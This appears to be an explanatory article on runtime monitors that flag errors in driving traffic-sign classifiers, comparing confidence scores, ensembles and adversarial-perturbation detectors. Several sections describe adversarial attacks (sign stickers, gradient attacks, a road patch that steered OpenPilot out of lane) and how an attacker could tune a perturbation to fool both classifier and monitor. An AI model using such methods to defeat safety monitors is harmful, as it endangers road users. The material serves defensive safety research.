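# Adversarial-perturbation detectors, confidence scores and saliency maps as runtime signals of error in driving image classifiers

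## What can go wrong in a driving image classifier, and what does a runtime monitor do about it?

A driving image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture from a car's camera and gives it one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Self-driving cars use labels like these, as do speed-limit warnings in ordinary cars. Some of these labels are wrong, and a wrong label looks the same as a right one. A runtime monitor is a component that runs beside the network while the car drives and accepts or rejects each output. It can look for traces of deliberate tampering with the image (an adversarial perturbation), check the confidence score that comes with the label, or inspect a saliency map, which scores how much each pixel or region contributed to the output.

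### From pixels to a label

Researchers mostly test such monitors on traffic signs, so a network that labels one cropped sign is a useful example. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes the layers of a good early one, which a team from the Swiss institute IDSIA entered in a 2011 competition. The network receives the sign as 48 by 48 pixels with three colour values each, or 6,912 numbers. Its first layer slides 100 small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The second layer shrinks every map by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Two more rounds of filtering and shrinking leave 250 maps of three by three values. A layer of 300 units combines them, and a last layer outputs 43 numbers, one for each class of sign. Training on many labelled pictures adjusts the filters until the right class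 tends to get the largest number.

Those 43 numbers are the logits, raw scores with no fixed scale. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. For class i with logit z_i, the probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_43)).

Suppose a 50 km/h sign yields a logit of 6 for "speed limit 50", 4 for "speed limit 30" and 1 for "speed limit 80", with all other logits far below zero. The three exponentials are about 403, 55 and 3, so the probabilities are roughly 88%, 12% and under 1%. The label is "speed limit 50", and the softmax confidence, which is the largest probability, is 88%. The probabilities must add up to 100% over the 43 listed classes, so a sign that belongs to none of them still gets a label, possibly with a high probability.

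Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, still use this recipe. Their recogniser, built for a small in-car computer, locates signs in the video, crops each one with a little margin, and passes the crop to a larger network with a softmax over 41 sign categories. They also found that three leading sign recognisers lost 20 to 30 percentage points on a standard detection score when moved from still images to continuous video, where motion blurs the signs and other vehicles hide parts of them. Accuracy figures near 99% for sign classifiers generally come from still crops, so they probably overstate accuracy on video.

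Most of the crops come from two datasets. Stallkamp and colleagues built GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, from about ten hours of daytime driving video. It has 51,840 images in 43 classes. Its US counterpart, UCSD's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, has 7,855 annotations of 47 sign types on 6,610 video frames, some in colour and some in greyscale.

### Three causes of error

An in-distribution error is a wrong label on the kind of image the network was trained on. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) attributes such errors to networks with too little capacity, training data with too little variety, and overfitting, where a network learns the noise in its training images along with the pattern. On GTSRB, for example, IDSIA's entry, a committee of several networks like the one above, labelled 99.46%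 of the 12,630 test images correctly, against 99.22% for the best human tester. Stallkamp and colleagues traced more than 15% of the committee's roughly 68 errors to one physical diamond-shaped right-of-way sign. The committee labelled about half the pictures of that sign correctly and failed on those where overexposure had washed out the yellow centre. On speed-limit signs, most of the competing methods and the human testers tended to recognise the round shape but get the number wrong.

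An out-of-distribution input is an image unlike the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds, and the difference affects what a monitor can achieve. In the first, the sign's type is not among the network's classes, so every label is wrong. In the second, the sign is familiar but the conditions are unusual (fog, snow, a failing camera), so a correct label exists and the network may well give it. For a network trained only on GTSRB's daytime images, a sign type that Germany introduced after 2010 would be the first kind, and a stop sign at night would be the second.

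An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or object that someone has chosen to make the network err. The attacker may alter the digital image directly or, in a physical attack, alter the real scene, for instance by putting stickers on a sign. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines painted on a road so that a network takes them for a lane marking. Ordinary damage can also cause errors. IDSIA's committee failed on a few signs because of graffiti and reflections, but nobody had chosen these to fool it. An attacker searches for the changes that do the most harm, and can aim for errors that the network makes with high confidence.

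The three causes overlap slightly. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) list a threat in which an attacker puts a previously unseen object in front of a car, which is an out-of-distribution input used as an attack. Ferreira and colleagues nonetheless give a practical reason to distinguish the causes. A monitor may catch errors from some causes better than from others, so its tests should include every cause that a safety analysis identifies.

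### How a wrong label becomes a hazard

An older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as hardware failures and software faults. But when a classifier misreads an overexposed sign, every component is usually working as its engineers built it. ISO (2022) addressed that gap in ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

The standard describes a causal chain that starts with a functional insufficiency, a weakness in the system. This may be a gap in the specification, as in ISO's example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody specified that sign. It may also be a technical limit, such as a classifier's low accuracy. The weakness lies dormant until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance of the drive, activates it. The component then produces an output insufficiency, which for a classifier means a wrong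 label. A wrong label can contribute to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, and ISO defines a hazard as the potential source of harm that this behaviour causes. In one example from the standard, an emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on other factors, such as whether the driver of a car close behind can react in time.

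*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), by four engineers at Bosch, applies the chain to neural networks. Its example is a road sign that requires drivers to stop but is of a kind new to the network. The lack of similar signs in training is the source of the weakness, the new sign is the triggering condition, the failure to recognise it is the output insufficiency, and the car's failure to stop is the hazardous behaviour. The paper adds that if the network confuses the new sign with a different sign that also requires a stop, the label is wrong but the car behaves correctly. A monitor that checks only labels would be right to raise an alarm in that case, but there would be no hazardous behaviour to prevent.

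Adversarial perturbations fit the chain less well. Abrecht and colleagues treat an adversarial patch that hides a stop sign from the network as another triggering condition, with the network's brittleness as the underlying weakness. But ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from ISO 21448 and assigns attacks on vehicle security vulnerabilities to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. It is unclear which standard covers a sticker on a public sign, which exploits a weakness in the car without touching it. Pavlitska and colleagues argue that neither a hazard analysis nor a threat analysis is enough alone, and they run both on the same perception system. Their threat analysis rates the risk from a crafted object in the scene as high because the object could cause a crash and the attack is moderately feasible. A second edition of ISO 21448 was at the working-draft stage in July 2026, and its stated scope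 still excludes cybersecurity threats.

For someone building a monitor, the distinction between safety and security matters mainly in testing. Fog does not change in response to the monitor, but an attacker who knows which monitor is in use can look for a perturbation that fools both the classifier and the monitor.

### What a monitor computes

A monitor checks the classifier's label before the vehicle responds to it. In its simplest form, it is a function that takes the image, anything it can read from inside the network, and the network's output, and returns a score that is higher for more suspicious outputs. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold and otherwise accepts the label. One obvious score is 1 minus the softmax confidence. The speed-limit sign above would score 0.12, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.4 would accept its label. That threshold rejects every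 label with confidence below 60%. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) uses the same cut-off in a worked example, after rescaling the logits.

A runtime monitor relies on a score because the correct label is unavailable on the road. Cheng and colleagues stress this as the main difference from monitoring other software, where a program can often measure the true state of the system and compare. In perception, a monitor can only infer an error. Besides examining how the network reached its output, they list redundancy (whether a second sensor agrees), domain knowledge (whether the result breaks a law of physics) and consistency over time (whether the sign changed from 50 to 80 between two frames).

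*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a small GTSRB experiment in which a network with three filter layers labels a sign, and a monitor then tests statistically how far the image departs from training images of the predicted class. The monitor uses the predicted class because the true class is unknown. If the label is wrong, the monitor compares the image with training images of the wrong class, and the difference may be large enough to reveal the error.

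Responding to an alarm can also be dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues note that the default responses are to hand control back to a human driver, who may need more time than the situation allows, or to brake hard, which is unsafe on a highway. A monitor that rejects too much therefore creates risks of its own, and any measure of its quality has to count alarms on correct labels as well as missed errors. Late alarms also leave less distance in which to respond. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so with a camera running at ten frames a second, it travels another 1.4 metres for every frame that passes before the alarm.

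### Counting hits and false alarms on ten images

The false alarm rate, called the false positive rate in machine learning, is the share of correct outputs that the monitor rejects. The detection rate, called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. The following example uses ten images with invented scores, ordered from least to most suspicious.

| Image | What the camera sees | Network's label | Correct? | Score |
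|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop sign, clear | stop | yes | 0.02 |
| B | Yield sign, clear | yield | yes | 0.04 |
| C | No-entry sign, clear | no entry | yes | 0.07 |
| D | Stop sign with adversarial stickers | speed limit 80 | no | 0.10 |
| E | 50 km/h sign, slightly blurred | speed limit 50 | yes | 0.15 |
| F | 30 km/h sign in low sun | speed limit 30 | yes | 0.30 |
| G | 80 km/h sign, far away | speed limit 60 | no | 0.40 |
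| H | Stop sign caked with snow | stop | yes | 0.55 |
| I | Sign of a type missing from training | no entry | no | 0.70 |
| J | Right-of-way sign, overexposed | yield | no | 0.90 |

Six labels are correct and four are wrong. With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor rejects H, I and J. It has caught two of the four errors, a detection rate of 50%, and has rejected one of the six correct labels, a false alarm rate of about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 adds G, which raises the detection rate to 75% at no extra cost. To catch D as well, the threshold has to drop below 0.10. At 0.09 the detection rate reaches 100%, but E and F now trigger alarms too, and the false alarm rate is 50%. (On the road, errors are far rarer than four in ten, which makes choosing a threshold a good deal harder than it looks here.)

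A monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate both depend on its threshold, so researchers often report the AUROC, which doesn't require choosing one. The AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate across all thresholds. This area equals the probability that the monitor scores a random error as more suspicious than a random correct output. A monitor that assigns scores at random gets 0.5, and one that ranks every error above every correct output gets 1.

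The toy set has four errors and six correct outputs, which make 24 pairs. Errors I and J each score higher than all six correct outputs, which gives 12 pairs in the right order. G scores higher than five correct outputs and D higher than three, which brings the total to 20. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in the right order, 20/24, or 0.83.

Without the stickered sign, the AUROC rises to 17/18, or 0.94. If the stickered sign is the only error counted, the AUROC is 3/6, exactly chance. A single AUROC over a mixed set of errors can therefore look respectable even when the monitor is useless against one of the causes, and it depends heavily on which errors the experimenter included.

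A monitor's measured performance also depends on what the experimenter counts as a correct detection. Many published monitors are designed to flag unusual inputs, and their developers evaluate them on that. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, who work on runway detection for landing aircraft, separate this aim from two others. One is checking that the system is within its specified operating conditions, such as weather or position. The other is flagging inputs on which this particular model fails, which they call "out-of-model-scope". This second aim is closest to what a driver would want. A network can classify an unusual image correctly and misclassify an ordinary one, so unusualness is at best a rough proxy for error.

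In the toy set, if we count only H (the snow) and I (the missing type) as unusual and grade the same scores on how well they pick out those two, the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.88, which is better than before. At a threshold of 0.5, the detection rate is now 100%. But the car could have used the network's label for H. J, which the network got wrong, now counts as a false alarm, and the monitor is not penalised for letting D and G through. Ferreira and colleagues argue for grading monitors on the model's actual errors, which seems clearly right for a car. Results from the two kinds of test should not appear in the same table column without a warning.

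### Where each signal looks

Schotschneider and colleagues sort monitors by whether they read the network's input, its internal representations (the values in the layers between pixels and logits), or its output. They consider only external monitors that leave the network unmodified, so that an engineer can add one without retraining the network or repeating its certification.

Softmax confidence belongs at the output. It is the cheapest of the three signals, since the network has already computed it.

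Saliency maps are harder to categorize, because a map has the shape of the input but its values depend on the network's internal computation. Schotschneider and colleagues give them no separate group. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that tracks a network's internal values backwards to build a saliency map, then compares the map's pattern with those from training images of the same class. They put this monitor under internal representations, which seems the better category because two networks can give the same picture the same label and still produce different maps.

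Schotschneider and colleagues list detectors of adversarial perturbations under both input monitors and output monitors. One input monitor measures how far an image can be altered before its label changes, a margin that is much smaller for adversarial images than for images the network labels correctly. One output monitor transforms the image, runs the network again and measures how much the class probabilities change. Both methods test how stable the label is under small changes, so the grouping reflects where each takes its measurement more than any difference in principle. Running the network several times per image takes time, which Ferreira and colleagues count as a main drawback of the approach in cars.

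Schotschneider and colleagues describe a typical weakness for monitors at each location. Input monitors detect obvious anomalies well but do poorly on subtle ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Internal monitors give more insight into the cause of an error but often need a lot of computing power. Output monitors are simple, but they are affected by the network's tendency to assign high confidence to wrong labels in unfamiliar scenes. The survey also includes a grid that uses ticks to rate each location for each cause of error. Internal monitors get the most ticks for out-of-distribution input, and every location gets at least one tick for every cause. The survey does not define what a tick means, and the grid probably reflects how much research has been done in each area more than how well the methods work.

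Most of the 16 methods in the survey's main table target out-of-distribution input or adversarial perturbations. The only one that targets all three causes of error is the traffic-sign monitor that Hacker and Seewig (2023) present in *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF*, which combines a perturbation detector, confidence scores and saliency maps.

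## How well does the network's own confidence reveal its errors?

A monitor that relies on softmax confidence needs only a threshold. Other monitors use different scores computed from the logits or compare the outputs of several networks. These methods detect a good share of the errors on ordinary images, but they do much worse on errors that the network makes with high confidence, which are the ones a car is most likely to act on.

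### Four scores from one set of logits

Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, define three scores that need only the class probabilities p_1 to p_n. One is softmax confidence. The margin is the largest probability minus the second largest. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_n ln p_n).

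It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln n when all n classes have equal shares. A fourth score, energy, comes directly from the logits:

E = −ln(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)).

Large logits give low energy. A monitor raises an alarm when the confidence or margin is too low, or when the entropy or energy is too high.

Suppose a network with three classes gives image A the logits (6, 4, 0) and image B the logits (6, 3, 3). In A, only one other logit is close to the highest, at 2 below it, while in B both others are 3 below. The table shows the four scores for both images before and after halving every logit.

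| Score | A | B | A, logits halved | B, logits halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Margin | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Entropy | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Energy | −6.13 | −6.09 | −3.35 | −3.37 |

With the original logits, B's label looks safer than A's by confidence, margin and entropy, but A's looks safer by energy. This is because A's runner-up logit of 4 adds more to the sum of exponentials in the energy score than B's two logits of 3 do together. A strong runner-up should cast doubt on a label, but here it lowers the energy and makes the label look safer.

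Halving the logits changes neither image's label, but it reverses which image has the higher softmax confidence. The confidence is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes and each gap is the winning logit minus that class's logit. A's gaps are 2 and 6, so S is 0.138. B's are 3 and 3, so S is 0.100 and B has the higher confidence. After halving, A's gaps are 1 and 3 and B's are 1.5 and 1.5, so S is 0.418 for A and 0.446 for B. A now has the higher confidence because B's two moderate gaps add more to S than A's small and large gaps together.

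### Calibration and ranking

Engineers rescale logits this way in temperature scaling, where they divide every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. The halved logits above correspond to T = 2. *Increasing Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks via Accuracy Monitoring* (Shao, Yang and Ren, 2020) describes the usual way to choose T, which is to find the value that minimises the average of −ln p over labelled validation images, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence score, which helps when a network is overconfident.

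Calibration aims to make labels with 90% confidence right 90% of the time. It is separate from the ability to rank errors below correct labels. A classifier that is right on 97% of signs and gives every label 97% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the wrong labels, so its AUROC is 0.5. If another classifier gives 60% to every correct label and 59% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 despite terrible calibration. A monitor needs good ranking to catch errors without many false alarms. It needs good calibration only if someone wants the threshold to have a fixed meaning, such as "reject any label with less than a 90% chance of being right".

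Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, write that temperature scaling improves calibration without changing the ranking by softmax confidence. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes within one image, and with two classes it doesn't change the order of the images either. With three or more classes it can change the order of the images, as A and B show, but the effect seems to be tiny in practice. In Kalita and Singh's 48 runs on four image collections, the average AUROC for detecting errors was 0.876 both with and without temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can therefore make thresholds meaningful, but it is unlikely to help detect more errors.

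Temperature scaling alone is unlikely to catch more errors, and its calibration holds only for images that resemble those used to choose the temperature. Shao and colleagues showed how quickly calibration breaks down by training a network on 43 classes of German traffic signs and comparing its average softmax confidence with its true accuracy on four test sets.

| Test set | True accuracy | Average confidence | After temperature scaling |
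|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs | 97.3% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Signs rotated and shifted at random | 84.0% | 93.9% | 80.0% |
| Rotated and shifted signs mixed with pictures that show no sign | 51.5% | 88.6% | 71.6% |
| Half rotated and shifted signs, half adversarial images | 42.9% | 91.8% | 68.8% |

Accuracy fell by more than half between the first row and the last, while average confidence fell by seven points. The last column is a hard test of temperature scaling, because Shao and colleagues chose the temperature using only 1% of each test set, the images on which their own method was least certain. Even so, no single temperature could suit all four rows, because the gap between confidence and accuracy varies too much between them.

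The network's confidence was far too high throughout, but it was still somewhat higher for correct labels than for wrong ones. On the half-adversarial set, a confidence threshold tuned on the rotated and shifted signs accepted 49% of the labels, while 43% of all labels were correct. These similar figures could be a coincidence, but the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking quality, was 0.84, and random scores would have reached 0.57 at most.

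### Disagreement between several predictions

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles are both attempts to check whether a slightly different network would have given the same answer. A single set of probabilities cannot show this.

Many networks contain dropout layers, which switch off units at random during training to keep the network from depending on a few of them. Engineers normally disable dropout after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, pass the same image through the network perhaps 20 times, and get slightly different probabilities each time. An ensemble gets varied predictions from separate networks, usually of the same design, trained independently from different random starting values.

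A monitor can turn the resulting sets of probabilities into a score in several ways. It can average them and use the highest average as the confidence. It can compute the variation ratio, which is the share of passes whose top class differs from the most common top class. Or it can compute the mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual passes. Suppose there are two classes and every pass gives 50% to each. The averaged probabilities and each individual pass have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is 0. Every pass gives the same result, that the image is ambiguous. If half the passes instead give 100% to one class and half give 100% to the other, the averaged probabilities are the same, but each pass has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 0.69. The difference between passes suggests that the network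 did not learn from training how to classify such an image.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses a simpler measure for stop signs, the standard deviation of the probabilities from several separately trained networks. It calls this a heuristic substitute for each network's uncertainty.

These methods need more computing resources than softmax confidence. Twenty dropout passes take about twenty times as long as one, unless the hardware can run them in parallel, and an ensemble has to store and run every member. Disagreement can also miss errors, because networks trained on the same images may all give the same wrong label to a type of sign that those images lack.

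### Results on traffic signs

Weiss and Tonella tested eleven such scores on images of European traffic signs, in which some classes are much more common than others and many images are poor quality. They used validation images to set each score's threshold for a chosen false alarm rate, then tested the scores on regular and artificially corrupted images.

Without a monitor, the single network labelled 81% of the regular images correctly. A monitor based on its softmax scores, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, accepted about 89% of the images, and about 90% of the accepted labels were right. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, it accepted about three quarters of the images, and accuracy on those rose to about 97%. The monitor therefore caught roughly half the errors at the first setting and almost nine in ten at the second. Results on the corrupted images were similar,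 but corruption such as noise or blur is a milder test than a sign type missing from the training data.

Weiss and Tonella ranked methods by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on accepted labels and the share of images they accepted. On traffic signs, plain softmax confidence had the best average rank, 2.42, followed by entropy at 2.92 and the margin at 3.17. The best ensemble method, the variation ratio, had an average rank of 4.5, and the dropout methods had average ranks between 5.5 and 6.6.

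The ranks exaggerate the differences. At the 1% setting on regular images, the combined scores were nearly identical, at about 0.89. Ensembles had higher accuracy on accepted labels (92% to 94%) but accepted fewer images, and the combined score gives equal weight to accuracy and the share of images accepted. A manufacturer that worries more about errors than about alarms could prefer the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and airplanes, the order was reversed. Softmax confidence had an average rank of 9.67, and the best ensemble score had 1.33. Weiss and Tonella conclude that no method is best everywhere and that engineers should compare several on the system they intend to monitor. They also found that about 20 dropout passes or ensemble members were enough for most scores.

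### Comparisons from 2026

Recent work on other kinds of images has mostly confirmed that plain softmax confidence is hard to beat at detecting a network's errors. The main change from earlier findings is that energy scores do badly at this task.

In Kalita and Singh's 48 runs, the average AUROC for detecting errors was 0.876 for softmax confidence, 0.874 for the margin (computed from logits), 0.870 for entropy and 0.784 for energy. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 20 scores on corrupted and otherwise unusual versions of images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Softmax confidence reached 0.854 and energy 0.774 for one widely used network, compared with 0.832 and 0.675 for another. Researchers designed energy to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and at that task it did as well as softmax confidence in Kalita and Singh's tests. The example of A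 and B shows one way energy can go wrong on ordinary errors.

The choice between softmax confidence and entropy hardly matters. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of a ten-class image classifier, the two ranked the test images almost identically, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000. Reversals like the one between A and B evidently have little effect when one class has most of the probability.

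*ShiftGuard* tried to improve on confidence by adding the distance between the image's features (the numbers in the layer just before the logits) and those of training images. This combination detected errors less well than confidence alone. Shin and Kim also added such a distance. Their combination, called CANARY, matched or beat softmax confidence on AUROC in 379 of 385 test conditions, though the average gain for the three networks they highlight was less than 0.01.

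Shin and Kim attribute the difficulty to most distances duplicating what confidence already measures. Training pushes the features of different classes apart, so an image far from the centre of its class tends to have low confidence as well. To find information that softmax confidence discards, CANARY first removes the directions in which the features vary most, then measures how unusual the remainder is for the predicted class. One of their networks describes each image with 768 features, which confidence reduces to a single number. Near any given image, a small change in the features alters the confidence along one direction but has practically no effect along 767 other independent directions. An image can therefore be unusual in many ways without any loss of confidence.

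Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class in every respect, because neither confidence nor distance will reveal it. Such errors could be common with traffic signs, where many classes differ only in a digit or a small symbol, but none of these 2026 comparisons used traffic signs.

### Training a second network to find confident errors

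A threshold on softmax confidence misses every error made with confidence above it. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues argued in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (2022) that those are the errors that matter, since nobody would rely on a low-confidence label. They proposed a second network that learns where the first one is weak.

Scholz and colleagues used a small classifier that labelled 90.48% of the GTSRB test images correctly. They ran it on 7,840 held-back training images and computed its loss on each, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct class. They marked an image as risky if the loss was above 0.005, which means that the correct class got less than 99.5%. They then trained a second network to predict this mark from the image alone. They also tried a cut-off of 0.6, which is closer to the minimum loss for a wrong label, 0.69, where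 the correct class gets half the probability. The second network failed to learn that distinction, which they attribute to a shortage of risky examples, since a fairly accurate classifier makes few mistakes.

The table compares this monitor with a softmax threshold of 0.8 on the same classifier. The last two rows follow from the published figures.

| | Softmax threshold | Loss-based monitor |
|---|---|---|
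| Errors caught | 76.0% | 77.9% |
| Images rejected | 14.8% | 44.7% |
| False alarm rate | 8.4% | 41.2% |
| Error rate among accepted labels | 2.7% | 3.8% |

About a quarter of the classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.8, and the second network caught some of these. But it caught barely more errors in total than the softmax threshold, so it must have missed nearly as many low-confidence errors that the threshold caught. It also rejected two in five correct labels, including every image from three rare classes. Scholz and colleagues concede that the threshold offers the better trade-off overall, and present their method as a proof of concept. The second network is clearly worse as a replacement for confidence, but it might still be useful as an addition if it could be restricted to labels that the threshold would accept.

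In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) use a more direct version of the idea. They train a second network on held-out images, each marked by whether the first network labelled it correctly. The second network needs no access to the first network's internals, and once trained it can predict whether the first network will label an image correctly before that network has run. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with 100 classes and photographs of house numbers, using deliberately weak classifiers (64%, 23% and 20% accuracy). For each confidence score, they measured the classifier's accuracy on the highest-scoring share of labels, which gives points on a risk-coverage curve. MetaErr beat softmax confidence by at most 2.3 percentage points, and averaging the two scores did slightly better than MetaErr alone.

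Even this small advantage is doubtful, because some of the figures are impossible. A classifier that is right on 64.08% of all images can be right on at most 91.5% of any 70% of them, since 64.08/70 is 0.915. When 70% of the images are kept, Totakura and Chakraborty report 91.51% for MetaErr, which would require a practically perfect ranking, and 92.54% for the average of MetaErr and softmax confidence, which is above the maximum. Several of their other entries, including some for energy, also exceed what the classifier's accuracy allows. The evaluation probably contains a mistake. They also report no tests on traffic signs or on an accurate classifier, which would leave even fewer errors to learn from.

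### Unfamiliar images

High confidence on unfamiliar images has a partly mathematical cause. Most image classifiers contain a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This makes the network piecewise linear. If an image's pixel values keep changing steadily in one direction, the image eventually reaches a region where every logit changes at a constant rate. Suppose the two leading logits start equal and grow by 0.5 and 0.3 per unit of distance. At 10 units the gap is 2, and with only these two classes the confidence is 88%. At 50 units the gap is 10 and the confidence is above 99.99%, although the evidence for either class has not improved. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that ReLU networks behave like this in almost every direction.

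Pixel values are bounded, so no camera image can move outwards forever. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall with distance, but it doesn't predict the confidence for any particular picture. Measured results are mixed. In the third test set of Shao and colleagues, 12,000 of the 30,000 images came from CIFAR-10. If the signs in that set had the same average confidence as in the second set, the network classified the CIFAR-10 pictures as traffic signs with an average confidence of about 81%. This is much too high for pictures of cats and airplanes, but it is lower than the 94% for signs, so a threshold could still separate many of them. Kalita and Singh similarly found that softmax confidence separated photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, on which their networks were trained, with an AUROC of 0.89.

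The hardest cases are unfamiliar objects that look like something familiar. Mishra and colleagues' sign recogniser labelled a decorative blue roadside board as a direction sign with a confidence of 89%. The board was a blue rectangle with white text, as are the direction signs in the training data. Two actual direction signs with unusual layouts got the same label with confidences of only 52% and 50%. The system's own cut-off of 60% would have accepted the one label that was clearly wrong and rejected two that were arguably right. (A sign that the system fails to locate in the video has no confidence score at all, so this kind of monitor cannot notice it.)

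### Attacks that raise confidence and attacks that lower it

An adversarial perturbation can make confidence misleading by raising the probability the network gives to a wrong class. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers with projected gradient descent, a standard method that changes the pixels in small steps. Each step increases the loss, −ln p for the correct class, while keeping the total change to any colour value within a fixed limit. Reducing the probability of the correct class raises that of the others, and usually one of them gets most of the increase. The attack continues for a set number of steps even after the predicted label changes, so the wrong class usually keeps gaining probability.

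Kalita and Singh then measured how well low confidence identified the attacked images. The AUROC was 0.37, which is below chance, with a budget of 2 levels out of 255, 0.105 with 4 levels, and 0.023 with 8. At the largest budget, a random attacked image had higher confidence than a random clean one about 98% of the time. A monitor could instead raise an alarm when confidence is suspiciously high, but an attacker could easily respond by stopping a few steps earlier. Comparing the softmax output before and after a mild transformation of the image worked better against this attack.

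Other attacks leave confidence lower. Shao and colleagues made their adversarial signs with DeepFool, which looks for a small change that just moves the image into another class. At the boundary between two classes, their probabilities are equal, so confidence can be no higher than 50%. Average confidence on the attacked signs was about 90%, by the same kind of estimate as before, so many of them must have ended up well past the boundary. This was still a little below the average for the unattacked signs, which fits with the useful ranking on that test set.

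*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reports a much clearer drop in confidence in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. OpenPilot's network takes camera images and outputs the left and right lane lines, a confidence score for each line, and a predicted path. The attack was a patch on the road, made to look like ordinary dirt, with a pattern optimised to steer the car out of its lane. Confidence in the lane lines fell sharply as the car approached the patch, but stayed fairly stable on normal roads and when the researchers added noise that did not affect the steering.

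In OpenPilot, the fall in confidence made the attack more effective. The system steers along an average of the lane lines and the predicted path, weighted by the confidence scores. When confidence in the lines fell, the predicted path received more weight, and the patch had bent that path towards the edge of the lane.

Jiao and colleagues concluded that the confidence score could signal an attack but not measure its extent, so they used it only as a trigger. When confidence fell below a threshold, their modified system slowed the car and estimated the uncertainty of each point on the lane lines, partly with Monte Carlo dropout. With 20 passes per image, it still processed about 20 images a second. In simulated attacks, the original system drifted sideways by 0.8 to 1.2 metres and the modified one by 0.1 to 0.4 metres. Several changes contributed to this improvement, so these results do not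 isolate the effect of the confidence signal.

These results probably differ because the attackers optimised different things. An attacker who targets a class label usually works on the same probabilities from which the monitor computes confidence, so a strong attack also raises confidence. An attack that stops soon after the label changes should leave confidence lower. The road patch targeted the car's path, which did not require the network to remain confident about the lane lines. Low confidence is thus a reasonable warning sign when the attacker has no reason to control it. An attacker who knows that a monitor checks the lane-line scores could include them in the optimisation, but Jiao and colleagues did not test such a patch.

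## How can a monitor tell that an image has been adversarially perturbed?

A monitor can detect an adversarial perturbation by changing the image slightly and checking whether the network's output changes, or by measuring how far the image, or the network's internal response to it, departs from clean training data. Many detectors reach an AUROC above 0.9 on digital attacks, although results vary widely with the attack. They are less useful for catching the classifier's ordinary mistakes, which involve no tampering.

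### How a small change alters the label

Most research on digital attacks limits the attacker with a bound called epsilon (ε). The attacker may change every colour value in the image, but none of them by more than ε. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then

|x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

Researchers give ε either in levels out of 255 or as a fraction of the full range, so 8 levels is about 0.03. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) lists two other ways to limit an attack, by the number of pixels changed or by the Euclidean size of the whole change. A sticker changes a small part of the image by a large amount, so it exceeds the ε bound.

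A network's response to such small changes is roughly linear, so their effects on the logits add up. Suppose a network receives 6,912 colour values, like the IDSIA traffic-sign network, and its logit for "speed limit 50" is 2 higher than its logit for "speed limit 30". Suppose also that moving any one colour value across its full range would shift this gap by 0.05. With ε at 4 levels out of 255, a single value can shift the gap by less than 0.001. But the attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each value so that every shift favours "speed limit 30". Together the shifts move the gap by 6,912 × 0.05 × 4/255, or about 5.4, which is more than enough to take the image across the decision boundary, where the two logits are equal. If the directions are random, as with camera noise, most of the shifts cancel and the gap typically moves by only about 0.07.

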